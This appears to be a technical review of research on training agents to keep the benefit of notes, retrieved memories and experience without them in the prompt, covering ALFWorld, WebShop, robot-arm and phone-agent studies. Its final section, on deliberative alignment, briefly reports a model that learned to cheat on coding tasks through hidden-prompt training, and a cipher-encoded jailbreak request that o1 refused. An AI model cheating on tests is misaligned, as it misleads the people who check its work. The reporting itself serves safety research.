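In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) object that SKILL0 compares performance with and without notes only to decide which files to keep. Within any one update, all attempts at a task have the same prompt. If that prompt includes the note, the update rewards every success equally, whether or not the agent would have succeeded without it. Lin and colleagues call this "internalization blindness".

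Their remedy is to mix attempts with and without the note in the same update. Mixing alone is not enough, because aided successes raise the average against which GRPO judges the unaided ones. SKILLC therefore computes the advantage as

A = A_all + 0.4 (A_same ± C).

A_all compares an attempt with all the others, and A_same compares it only with attempts that had the same kind of prompt. C is proportional to the gap between the success rates with and without the note, so it is zero if the note no longer helps. The method adds C for attempts without the note and subtracts it for attempts with the note.

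Suppose the agent succeeds in all four attempts with a note and in one of four without it, a gap of 0.75. If C is at full strength and these eight attempts are the whole batch, the advantages are as follows.

| Attempt | Ordinary GRPO | SKILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the note | +0.77 | +0.47 |
| Success without the note | +0.77 | +1.77 |
| Failure without the note | −1.29 | −1.22 |

The unaided success now counts almost four times as much as an aided one. As the gap closes during training, the method also gives the note to fewer attempts. It permanently withdraws a file once that file's smoothed gap turns negative.

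Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B without notes and averaged five runs. SKILLC solved 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 74.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 85.9% and 70.9% for SKILL0. Without the paired attempts, SKILLC's ALFWorld score fell to 87.3%. The gain was largest on tasks with two objects, where success rose from 55.5% to 88.9%. Success fell from 100% to 88.5% on the simplest tasks, which involve picking up one object and placing it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap is too small on easy tasks to guide training, and that the method may withdraw the notes for those tasks too soon.

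Two other results weaken the case for SKILLC. Lu and colleagues report 89.8% on ALFWorld for their 7-billion-parameter agent, although it is a vision-language model and so not directly comparable. More importantly, GiGPO reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop without notes. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. Assigning credit to individual actions more accurately thus worked as well on ALFWorld as the notes and the contrast together.

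### SIRI copies the actions that notes improved

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, combine GiGPO with a form of imitation that closely resembles rejection fine-tuning with hidden help. Training has three phases:

1. The agent practises without notes until it has enough successful attempts.
2. It summarises its own successes into notes. For each task, it then makes half of its attempts with retrieved notes and half without, which shows whether the notes help.
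3. It continues this practice, and an added loss trains it to reproduce useful aided actions without seeing the notes.

The added loss is

−(1/Z) Σ κ log π(y | x, earlier tokens),

where y is a token from an aided attempt, x is the prompt without notes and Z is the number of tokens that count. The weight of each token is

κ = 1[aided] · 1[Δ > 0] · 1[action] · max(A, 0) / Ā.

Each of the first three factors is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Δ is the average return of the aided attempts at the task minus that of the unaided ones. A is GiGPO's advantage for the action, and Ā is the average of the positive advantages.

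If κ were 1 for every token of a successful aided attempt and 0 for all other tokens, the method would be rejection fine-tuning with the notes hidden. In SIRI, κ instead depends on whether the notes helped on the task as a whole, and it gives more weight to better actions. A good action in a failed attempt can also receive weight if its own advantage outweighs the penalty for the failure.

The loss skips the agent's reasoning, which avoids training the agent to cite notes it can't see. But the formula appears to leave that reasoning among the earlier tokens. If so, the student predicts each action after reading reasoning that a copy of the agent wrote while it could see the notes. That reasoning may already state the action, which would give the student little practice in working it out.

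He and colleagues ran the removal test on WebShop both before and after the third phase.

| Agent (Qwen2.5-7B) | Notes in prompt | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, never had notes | No | 72.8 |
| SIRI after phase 2 | Yes | 80.5 |
| SIRI after phase 2 | No | 71.9 |
| SIRI after phase 3 | No | 81.3 |

Before the third phase, removing the notes lowered the agent's score by 8.6 points, even though half of its attempts in the second phase had no notes. After the third phase, the agent did as well without notes as it previously had with them. This is the clearest evidence among these papers that a separate imitation step moves the benefit of notes into the weights. However, it comes from one run, and the agent also kept practising during the third phase, which may explain some of the 9.4-point gain. On ALFWorld, SIRI's lead over GiGPO was smaller (93.0% compared with 90.8%).

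He and colleagues did not test the condition Δ > 0 separately, and with so few attempts the condition must often give the wrong result. If a note has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time, four attempts with the note will still produce more successes than four without it in 36% of cases. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, found similar noise in practice. Even with eight attempts per condition, two independent estimates of a note's benefit had opposite signs 16% of the time. Such errors should do limited harm in SIRI, because the agent still copies only actions with a positive advantage.

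### EDGE and the cost of bad notes

In *EDGE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agent also makes half of its attempts with retrieved experience and half without. When the aided attempts do better, the method trains the agent on all the attempts with reinforcement learning and adds on-policy context distillation. Otherwise, it uses only the unaided attempts and skips the distillation.

Without this check, the method did worse than GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.4% of ALFWorld tasks with the full method, 83.6% without the distillation and 72.3% without the check, compared with 82.1% for GRPO. Unlike SIRI's loss, the distillation doesn't filter for good actions, so a misleading note can affect every token. Notes also go out of date. When Xie and colleagues kept a fixed set of notes throughout training, its average benefit turned negative after about 100 steps.

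Without the notes, the agent scored 96.0% of what it scored with them. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the gain was retained, and an agent that had learned to ignore its notes would get 100%. If the score with notes is 90.4%, the score without them is about 86.8%, which preserves 57% of the lead over GRPO.

SkillScaffold includes a more informative control. Its agent writes notes about its own attempts and practises with a note only when the note makes past successes more probable or past failures less probable. Tested without notes, Qwen3-8B solved 94.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.6% for GRPO. The control, which learned to write notes but never practised with them, reached 90.3%. This suggests that about half of the improvement over GRPO came from practising with notes and the rest from the other changes to training.

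Zhong and colleagues also tracked training tasks on which notes had helped early on. Success on these tasks without notes later rose by 29.6 points on ALFWorld and 65.0 points on a set of simulated science experiments. They interpret this as transfer from the notes, but further practice would have raised success anyway.

### The missing rejection fine-tuning baseline

None of SKILL0, SKILLC, SIRI and EDGE includes a baseline that applies rejection fine-tuning to successes achieved with the notes and then removes the notes. The closest is the "Reject Sampling" row in SKILL0's results on seven sets of search questions. Reject Sampling averages 26.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 34.8% with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.8% and 44.4% for SKILL0.

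Lu and colleagues do not say how they obtained this row. They follow the setup of *Search-R1* (2025), which trained its fine-tuned baselines on two of the seven question sets, so they may have taken the row from that paper. Nothing suggests that this model ever had skill notes. If it didn't, the comparison can't show how well rejection fine-tuning would retain their benefit.

One question set, Bamboogle, also accounts for much of SKILL0's lead. Without it, the lead over "Reject Sampling" shrinks from 14.3 to 9.5 points for the smaller model and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the larger one. The lead over AgentOCR, a similar agent trained without notes, shrinks to 1 point for the smaller model and disappears for the larger one.

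SIRI's second phase already produces the data for the missing baseline. A developer could take the successful attempts made with notes, delete the notes and fine-tune the agent on those attempts. Testing that agent without notes would show whether SIRI's more elaborate weights work better than simply filtering for success.

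## A pre-registered comparison on a robot arm

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026), a study of a simulated robot arm, comes close to providing the baseline that the skill-note papers lack. Tu collected attempts from a model with retrieved lessons in its prompt, trained four adapters on those attempts with the lessons removed, and tested each adapter with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, the adapters reached the target in 15 to 26 of 100 attempts, about as often as the untrained model. With retrieval, they reached it in 49 to 55, compared with 48 for the untrained model. Tu registered the main predictions before training, so readers can tell the planned tests from patterns noticed afterwards.

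### Four adapters from one set of attempts

The arm has to bring its tip within 5 cm of a cube. In each round, the model, Gemma-4-31B, receives a camera image and outputs a position, and a controller moves the arm towards that position. An attempt fails after 40 rounds, or after five in a row without progress.

After every attempt, the model writes a lesson. When a new attempt begins, the system finds earlier attempts that started with a similar image and arm position, and adds their lessons, outcomes and starting images to the prompt. The memory store holds 547 entries.

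Tu selected 992 rounds in which the arm made progress during successful attempts, and fine-tuned each adapter on them for one pass. This first stage is rejection fine-tuning on single rounds, with the help hidden. A second stage reused these rounds and added 1,799 that Tu marked as undesirable.

The four adapters trained on the same rounds but learned to write different text. All of them learned to write the action, and some also learned to write the teacher's reasoning, a summary of the retrieved lessons, or both. The table gives successes in 100 attempts.

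| Text the adapter learned to write | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22 | 48 |
| Actions | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Lesson summary and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Lesson summary, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |

The untrained model's 22 comes from a separate run with other starting positions. All the other figures use the same 100 starting positions.

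### The same weights with and without retrieval

Tu's main planned comparison was between an adapter trained on lessons, reasoning and actions and one trained on actions alone. The first succeeded 26 times and the second 25, so adding the lessons and reasoning made no detectable difference. But both adapters learned from actions that the teacher had chosen with access to the lessons, so this comparison can't show whether the benefit of the memory moved into the weights.

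Comparing the adapters with the untrained model is more informative. The best adapter has a retained share of (26 − 22) / (48 − 22) = 15%. The four adapters together succeeded in 85 of 400 attempts (21%), slightly below the untrained model's 22%. Allowing for chance, training kept at most roughly a third of the benefit. The study has no practice control, which would show whether training did damage that hid a real transfer.

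The most important comparison keeps the weights fixed and changes only the prompt. When Tu attached the store, the adapter trained on reasoning and actions went from 15 successes to 49. Its gain of 34 points was larger than most because it had the lowest score without retrieval. The other three adapters gained 27, 28 and 36 points, and the untrained model gained about 26. With retrieval, the four adapters averaged 52.5 successes, not clearly better than the untrained model's 48.

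The simulator also had a fault that reset it after 24 seconds without ending the attempt, so longer attempts continued from a new starting position. Counting only successes before the reset lowers the scores without retrieval (from 15 to 12 and from 26 to 19, for example) and barely changes the scores with retrieval, but it doesn't change any of the conclusions.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger comparison with text-based agents, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They had Qwen3.5-9B work through 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single code repository or database. Keeping earlier attempts in the prompt raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, more than any method that only updated the weights. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Agents with earlier attempts in the prompt looked up less information but often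 skipped checks that the current task needed. Reinforcement learning restored some of those checks, so it seems to have helped the agent use its memory well.

### The average correction and the situation-specific one

To explain the robot result, Tu measured the first move, which is how far the model sends the arm to one side of its starting point in round 1. One unit is 0.45 cm, and the sign gives the direction.

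| Model | Average first move | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without memory | −23.5 | not given |
| Teacher, with memory | −15.8 | not given |
| Trained on all three kinds of text, without retrieval | −16.7 | 8.5 |
| Trained on reasoning and actions, without retrieval | −15.8 | 10.1 |
| Trained on reasoning and actions, with retrieval | −7.1 | 14.4 |

The average first move of all four adapters shifted from the untrained model's to roughly the teacher's, even for the adapter that was never trained on lesson text or reasoning. Tu concludes that training transferred the average correction. With retrieval, the first move varied much more between attempts, which Tu interprets as evidence that the correction was suited to each situation.

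A wide spread could also be noise. Follow-up runs provide better evidence, because Tu checked whether the first move was larger when the situation called for a larger one. With retrieval, the actual and required sizes were positively correlated for the untrained model and the three other adapters (0.29 to 0.49). Without retrieval, the correlations were negative for all four adapters. The success rates also fit this reading. The adapters matched the teacher's average first move but succeeded about half as often or less, so that average can't explain the teacher's success.

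The trained adapters did respond to the situation later in an attempt. From the same start, two of them tended by the third round to deviate from their usual move in the same direction as the agent with retrieval. New camera images may explain this, since adapter and agent were aiming at the same cube.

Tu did not test the lessons' text and images separately, or give the agent lessons from unrelated situations. Unrelated lessons would have shown whether the benefit depends on matching the lesson to the situation. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) ran this kind of control in mathematics in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. When Qwen3-1.7B continued its own failed solutions, it reached the right answer in 37% of cases without help, 77% with the reference solution in its prompt, and 32% with the solution to another problem.

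### Why imitation can lose the situation-specific part

Theory predicts such a loss when a teacher acts on information that the student never sees. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* with a row of doors. Suppose there are four. The first earns 1 point but needs a code, which a player can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points each, and the good door changes every time. A teacher who knows which door is good always opens it. A student who imitates the teacher without that knowledge picks one of the three at random and averages −0.67 points, although entering the code would earn 1 point every time.

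In general, if s is the full situation and o the part the student can see, the best imitator is

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | o],

the average of the teacher's behaviour over all situations that look the same to the student. Hossain and colleagues prove the same for language models. They also show that the loss can't fall below I(A; R | Z), the mutual information between the teacher's next token A and the hidden text R, given what the student sees, Z. This quantity is zero if the hidden text adds nothing to what the student could predict from its own prompt.

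However, the theory doesn't make the robot result inevitable. The system retrieves lessons by the starting image and arm position, which the student also sees. With a fixed store, the same scene always retrieves the same lessons, so the mutual information is zero and a good enough student could learn the right correction for every scene. The student would necessarily miss some of the benefit only if the store changed while the teacher was collecting attempts.

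Tu's explanation that weights can only approximate a situation-dependent correction with a constant is therefore too strong. More likely, one pass over 992 rounds was too little training or the adapter was too small, and Tu acknowledges both possibilities. The adapters also left the image-processing part of the model unchanged.

Training can store situation-specific information when it repeats the information often enough. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour" and trained a student, which did not see the facts, to answer questions about them. Each question needed a different answer, so an average answer would have been useless. The student quickly learned answers of up to 32 tokens by imitating the teacher's text, while on-policy training took longer for longer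 answers. But this experiment ran for 200 passes and tested the student on the same facts used in training, whereas the robot has to work out corrections for new positions.

Combining reinforcement learning with distillation may also retain more, as the results of Xie and colleagues suggest.

### What the registered tests could detect

Pre-registration means recording predictions and tests in advance, so that a researcher can't pick whichever comparison turned out well. Few studies in this debate do it. *Experience Rot* (2026), a paper on how experience can mislead an agent, is one other example. It fixed its models, conditions, exclusion rules, predictions and analysis script before the run.

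Tu registered the hypotheses on 6 July 2026, before training, and the final statistical rules on 13 July, after the attempts but before calculating any p-values. The success counts were already visible in the logs by then, which weakens the second registration. But the planned test and its substitute led to the same conclusion in every comparison.

Tu pre-registered the comparison of 26 with 25 successes, and also the comparison of the 49 successes with retrieval to the 26 from the adapter trained on all three kinds of text. The second difference, 23 points, was significant (p = 0.0008). The comparison showing a rise from 15 to 49 successes on the same weights was exploratory, though chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a million times. The first-move analysis was also exploratory, although Tu had recorded predictions for it. Tu later registered new predictions and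 then ran the untrained model and the other three adapters with retrieval. Tu expected the untrained model to do worse than the trained one when both had retrieval, but found no clear difference.

Registering a test doesn't make it large enough. Tu's main prediction required an advantage of at least 10 points and significance at the 0.02 level. With 100 attempts per adapter and success rates near 25%, the standard error of the difference is

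√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.061, or 6.1 points.

Significance at that level requires a difference of 2.33 standard errors, or 14.2 points. An observed advantage of 10 points would therefore have failed the test, and a true advantage of 10 points would have reached significance only about one time in four. Raising that chance to four in five would take roughly 420 attempts per adapter. The 95% confidence interval for the observed 1-point difference runs from −11 to +13 points. Tu therefore withdraws the claim that the memory moved into the weights, but does not claim the opposite.

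The findings also come from one training recipe and one amount of data. Tu tested retrieval again on a harder task from the same family, in which two arms have separate goals and only the left arm counts toward the score. One adapter succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts without retrieval and 20 of 100 with it. The 6-point difference is not significant (interval −4.5 to +16.4).

This second test was also small for its purpose. Tu designed it to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point gain, but the teacher reached the left goal in only 28% of attempts, so matching the teacher would have added only 14 points. The store was also smaller, with 100 entries, and retrieval mostly rescued attempts that began close to the goal.

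The first moves on this task fit Tu's explanation less well. The teacher averaged −17.1, the trained adapter −4.8, and the adapter with retrieval −17.2, while the spread did not clearly change. Training failed to transfer even the average correction, and retrieval restored it. Tu suggests that the smaller training set of 511 rounds may be the cause. The evidence for separating average from situation-specific corrections therefore comes mainly from the first task.

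### How far this applies to rejection fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning would have stopped after the first stage. The second stage used KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed to learn from outputs marked only as desirable or undesirable. Let ρ = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] be the change in an output's log-probability since the first stage. KTO increases

σ(β(ρ − z)) for desirable outputs and σ(β(z − ρ)) for undesirable ones,

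where σ is the logistic function, z is a reference point based on how far the model has moved overall, and β is a constant. Training therefore makes the undesirable outputs less probable, and its effect on any output fades once that output has moved far enough from the reference point.

Tu reports no scores after the first stage alone. The second stage may have erased something learned in the first, since two of the adapters finished below the untrained model. It may also have helped, as failures did in some of the reinforcement learning experiments. But in both stages, the adapters learned to imitate only successful rounds chosen with the memory in view. If imitating them had moved much of the benefit into the weights, at least one adapter should have clearly beaten the untrained model. So the study is moderate evidence that one pass over about a thousand successful rounds is not enough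 on this task, and weak evidence about rejection fine-tuning with more data or more passes.

Before deleting a store, a developer can test whether the trained model can do without it. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes records only after the trained model without retrieval has passed a comparison with the base model with retrieval on held-out tasks. In Tu's experiment, the trained model without retrieval scored 26 and the base model with retrieval scored 48, so the store should stay. Keeping it slows each step from 11.2 seconds to 13.7.

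## Sorting experience between weights and prompt: phone agents

The robot study either kept or deleted the whole memory store. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, divided phone agents' experience into four kinds and tested each kind both as training data and as notes in the prompt. Two kinds worked better in the weights and two in the prompt. With each kind used where it worked better, agents solved 14.1 percentage points more of the new tasks than with no experience. Rejection fine-tuning on whole successful trajectories added only 0.7 points.

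The agents see screenshots of a phone and respond by tapping, swiping or typing. Most experiments used the simulated phone from *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), where a program checks each attempt by comparing the final state of the apps with the required one. Three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each made 20 attempts at 122 kinds of task. The test used 224 other kinds, 59 of them in apps the agents had never practised with. A smaller version of the experiment ran on AndroidWorld, which uses real Android apps.

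### Four kinds of item

Suppose the task is to add Tokyo to the saved cities in a weather app. Attempts at tasks like this yield four kinds of item:

- A locator gives the position of a named element on a screen, such as the button that opens the list of cities.
- A procedure is a short sequence of actions that recurs within one kind of task, such as tapping Add on a city's preview and then checking the list.
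- A state fact is a condition that must hold before an action succeeds, such as Tokyo not being in the list yet.
- A lesson pairs an action that failed in some state with the one that later succeeded there. Here it could be that pressing Back on the preview fails and tapping Add works.

In one illustrative episode, an agent with everything in its weights finds the list and opens Tokyo's preview but goes back without tapping Add. An agent with the locators in its weights and the procedure in its prompt saves the city.

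Wu and colleagues train an item into the weights by turning it into an example for an adapter. A locator becomes a screenshot with an instruction to tap the named element. A procedure becomes the steps of successful trajectories, with the sequence of subgoals as the model's reasoning. A lesson becomes a pair of actions, and training makes the successful one more probable relative to the failed one. They store items meant for the prompt as one-line notes. At every step, the system compares the app's current state with the state each item came from and adds the five closest matches to the prompt.

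A program uses fixed rules to extract the items from the names of screen elements and, on the simulated phone, from the apps' internal data. The agent can't see either source in its screenshots. The method needs records that many real apps don't provide.

### Recurrence and state-conditionality

Wu and colleagues measure two properties of each item before any training. Recurrence is how often the item comes up in unrelated tasks:

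r = share of attempts at other kinds of task in the same app that contain the same item.

State-conditionality is how much the item's content depends on the exact state of the app. The program takes pairs of occurrences of an item and checks whether their content agrees, for example whether a button is in the same position. It does this for pairs from nearly identical states and for pairs from loosely similar ones:

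κ = 1 − (agreement in loosely similar states / agreement in nearly identical states).

If a button's position agrees in 90% of the nearly identical pairs and 81% of the loosely similar ones, κ is 0.1. The calculation needs repeated occurrences, so it covers only about 6% of the procedures.

The table gives averages for the three models on the simulated phone. Gains are in percentage points over the agent with no experience.

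| Kind of item | Recurrence | State-conditionality | Gain in prompt | Gain in weights | Weights minus prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 6.7 | +4.9 |
| Lessons | 0.45 | 0.53 | not given | not given | +1.5 |
| State facts | 0.32 | 0.56 | 5.0 | 0.8 | −4.1 |
| Procedures | 0.05 | 0.66 | 5.2 | 1.0 | −4.2 |

A button's position matters in many tasks and rarely changes, while a procedure matters in one kind of task and only on certain screens. Procedures are in this way like the situation-specific corrections that training failed to transfer to the robot arm. A note helps with procedures because it can appear at the right moment. When Wu and colleagues chose notes by the task's wording and ignored the app's state, the gain from procedures fell from 5.2 points to 1.3, and the gain from state facts fell from 5.0 to 1.6.

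### What the sorting rule predicts

Wu and colleagues fitted a rule that sends a kind of item to the weights if

11.29 r − 5.73 κ − 1.28

is positive. To test it, they fitted it on two models and predicted the better place for each kind of item with the third model. It was right in all 24 combinations of item, model and test environment.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the held-out cases closely resembled those used for fitting. Each kind of item has almost the same recurrence and state-conditionality in every model's experience. A rule using only recurrence, with a cut-off of 0.35, would also have scored 24 out of 24. The test mainly shows that the pattern is the same across the three models.

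A further experiment is more convincing. Wu and colleagues split the lessons and the state facts by how often they recur, and predicted that the frequent ones would do better in the weights and the rare ones in the prompt. All 12 predictions were correct. For example, frequent state facts did 2.9 points better in the weights, although state facts as a whole did better in the prompt.

Recurrence seems to matter partly because a frequent item gets more training. Copying every procedure eight times in the training data added no information, but it raised the gain from training the procedures into the weights from 1.0 to 4.4 points. This nearly closed the gap with the prompt, and for Qwen3-VL-8B, training beat the prompt by about a point. Raising the learning rate tenfold added only one point. Whether an item works better in the weights or in the prompt therefore depends on how long the developer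 trains, as well as on the item.

### Rejection fine-tuning on whole trajectories

The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over the three models.

| Use of experience | MobileGym | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 21.8 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on whole trajectories | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| No training, up to three attempts per task | 23.9 | 25.3 |
| All items in the weights | 28.0 | 28.9 |
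| All items in the prompt | 28.5 | 30.2 |
| Sorted by the rule | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| Sorted the opposite way | 24.3 | 26.3 |

Wu and colleagues say rejection fine-tuning did poorly because whole trajectories lack some of what the items provide. Locators teach the model to find named elements, lessons use failed attempts, and notes appear only in matching states. Locators account for much of the difference. About 1,200 locator examples raised success by 6.7 points, while about 8,000 steps from successful trajectories raised it by 0.7. But the locator examples also contain element names and exact positions from the simulator's records, so the comparison isn't only between whole trajectories and their parts. A software agent that types commands has no obvious equivalent of a locator, so sorting might help it less.

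The 0.7-point gain may also understate what rejection fine-tuning can do. The procedure examples are steps from successful trajectories too, and training on them gained about as little until Wu and colleagues copied them eight times. More passes over the whole trajectories might also have helped, but the researchers didn't test this.

Reinforcement learning did much better on the same simulated phone. MobileGym's developers trained the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO for only ten updates, or about 960 attempts, and raised its success rate from 9.4% to 22.2%. The comparison is loose because their reward gave credit for partial success and their training tasks included apps that Wu and colleagues held out. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter coding agent got much worse after fine-tuning on its own successful trajectories,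 even though each had passed the tests and a filter for repetition.

Wu and colleagues also ran the baseline that the skill-note papers lack. The agent attempted the training tasks with notes in its prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the successful trajectories with the notes removed. On new tasks without notes, the fine-tuned agents gained 2.6 points from procedures and 2.1 from state facts, which is 51% and 43% of the 5.2 and 5.0 points gained with the notes in the prompt. Ordinary rejection fine-tuning, a rough control for the effect of practice, gained 0.7 points, and subtracting this from the fine-tuned agents' gains lowers the retained shares to 38% and 30%. Using notes to collect the trajectories thus made rejection fine-tuning more effective, even with fewer training examples, but about half or more of the notes' benefit still depended on having them in the prompt.

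### Practice and other models' trajectories

Most of the small gain from training on procedures comes from practice at the kinds of task the model already solved. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on its successes at such tasks, and it gained 0.6 points, compared with 0.9 from training on all its procedures. The two gains differed by at most 1.1 points for each of the five models they tested. Practice helped the larger models more, adding 6.3 points for GUI-Owl-32B, so the main results for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models may not hold for larger ones.

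Procedures from another model gave a very different result. The table shows how they changed Qwen3-VL-8B's score. Disagreement is how often Qwen3-VL-8B would have acted differently from the source model in the same state.

| Source of the procedures | Disagreement | As notes | As training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B itself | 16% | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16% | +2.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 16% | +4.8 | −1.4 |
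| GUI-Owl-8B | 46% | +3.6 | −7.5 |
| GUI-Owl-8B, retrained on Qwen3-VL-8B's successes | 17% | +4.4 | −2.0 |

Notes helped regardless of which model they came from, but training on any other model's procedures hurt performance. Wu and colleagues attribute the harm to disagreement between the models, and retraining GUI-Owl reduced both the disagreement and the harm. But disagreement can't explain why Qwen3-VL-8B got worse when trained on procedures from related models, since it disagreed with them no more than with its own earlier attempts.

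Some of the damage may come from the style of the trajectories. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), a coding agent trained on successful trajectories from o3-mini stopped calling tools, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its actions in separate turns. Joining those turns made the same trajectories useful. In *Weasel* (2026), training a web agent on another model's reasoning sometimes left it worse than before. The paper's method keeps the expert's actions but has the student model write its own reasoning for them.

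Training on another model's experience does not always do harm. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on four teacher models' successes at the same command-line tasks. Depending on the teacher, the trained student solved between 15.5% and 20.6% of the test tasks, up from about 3.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was a better teacher than Qwen3.5-Plus, which is from the student's own family. The student could do very little at first, so it had more to learn from any teacher. This fits another finding by Wu and colleagues, that training helps more when the source solves tasks the learner can't.

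### Notes after training

Wu and colleagues tested whether training changes how agents use notes by replaying individual steps with and without the note. Before training, the note changed the agent's action in 42% of steps. After training on the same items, it did so in 22% of steps for procedures, about 18% for state facts, 16% for locators and 15% for lessons. The share fell most for the items that recurred most often. For the most frequent third of locators, it fell from 65% to 7%.

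Wu and colleagues conclude that the notes had become redundant. The results for locators support this, since adding the notes to a trained model raised its score by only 0.1 points. The results for state facts support it less well, because the notes still added 3.5 points after training, even though the agent acted on them less than half as often as before. With the notes in its prompt, the model trained on state facts scored 4.3 points above the starting score, while the untrained model gained 5.0 points from the same notes. Training may have made the agent less likely to use notes that still helped it. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a similar effect in question answering, where fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows makes it rely more on its memory and less on the text it is given.

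### Old weights and new notes

An app update can make what an agent learned in training wrong. Wu and colleagues tested this with OpenApps, a set of six simple apps in two versions, by training agents on items from the old version and testing them in the new one. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points, while notes from the new version raised the untrained agents' success by 3.3 points. The notes did not undo the damage from the outdated training, since agents with both scored 2.7 to 12.7 points lower than agents with the notes alone.

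The next table covers the steps at which the two versions first required different actions.

| Items | Followed the new note | Followed the old training | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low recurrence | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| High recurrence | 43% | 21% | 36% |

Agents followed the old training less often for frequent items than for rare ones. They were much more likely to do something that neither source supported, which suggests that the conflict disrupted their behavior.

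Even renaming actions can cause this kind of failure. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the available actions but kept a description of each in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 46% on ALFWorld with the original names and 47% and 52% with two sets of new ones. After fine-tuning on trajectories, it scored 51% with the original names but only 36.5% and 37.5% with the new ones. Fine-tuned agents often kept calling actions by their old names.

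Notes are easier to correct than weights and can be reused with a different model. Notes from Qwen3-VL-8B raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score by 3.2 points, while training the larger model on the same procedures lowered its score by 1.4 points.

### Other ways to decide

*PEAM* (2026), on agents that play Minecraft, also scores skills before training. Skills score higher when the agent is likely to reuse them and when they succeed in varied situations, and lower when they duplicate a trained skill or risk making the agent forget others.

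In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one model improve another agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and memory around it. The improved harness raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on new travel-planning tasks from 0.16 to 0.30. They then fine-tuned the agent on 82 of its own best trajectories from the improved harness. Back in the original harness, the better of two adapters scored 0.29, a retained share of about 95%, though the experiment had no practice control. On a web-browsing test, by contrast, the improved harness helped by showing the agent two pages of its history instead of one, and training on those trajectories added nothing. Tian and colleagues recommend training in the gains that come from changing what a model writes and keeping the harness for those that come from changing what it sees.

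A developer can also train first and decide afterwards which records to remove, as Yang and colleagues did with ENGRAM, the method from the previous section. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, they tested the trained model on five skills separately and removed the records for the three it passed. This took 331 of 600 records out of retrieval and lowered the answer score from 71.1 to 70.9. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 67.6, and removing nearly all the records straight after training lowered it to 66.8.

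## Safety training: rules removed from the prompt, and unwanted behaviour that survives filtering

By the phone study's rule, written safety rules should be trained into the weights, because the same few pages apply to many conversations. In 2024, OpenAI began doing this for its reasoning models with a method that closely resembles rejection fine-tuning, in which the rules are in the prompt when the model generates answers but removed when it trains on them. The same procedure can also transfer an unwanted tendency. In a 2025 experiment, a model wrote honest code under a prompt that encouraged cheating. After training on that code without the prompt, it cheated more often than before.

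### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data, then takes four steps.

1. It puts the safety rules that apply to a conversation in the prompt, and the model writes reasoning that refers to them, followed by an answer.
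2. A judging model that also sees the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. It deletes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the same judge supplies a reward.

The first three steps are rejection fine-tuning with the rules removed from the prompt. The judge needs the rules because a harmful request has no reference answer to compare the response against.

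Training on outputs that refer to hidden notes teaches a model to cite a text it can't see, a problem described in the first section, but here that is the purpose. The reasoning contains the rules and applies them, so the loss covers their content as well as the answer. OpenAI contrasts this with earlier methods such as Constitutional AI, which use written principles only to label the training data and leave the model to infer the rules from examples. In one example, a user asks o1, in a simple letter cipher, how to pay for a pornography site without the police tracing the payment. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message and recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and it then refuses.

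OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the rules' benefit moved into the weights.

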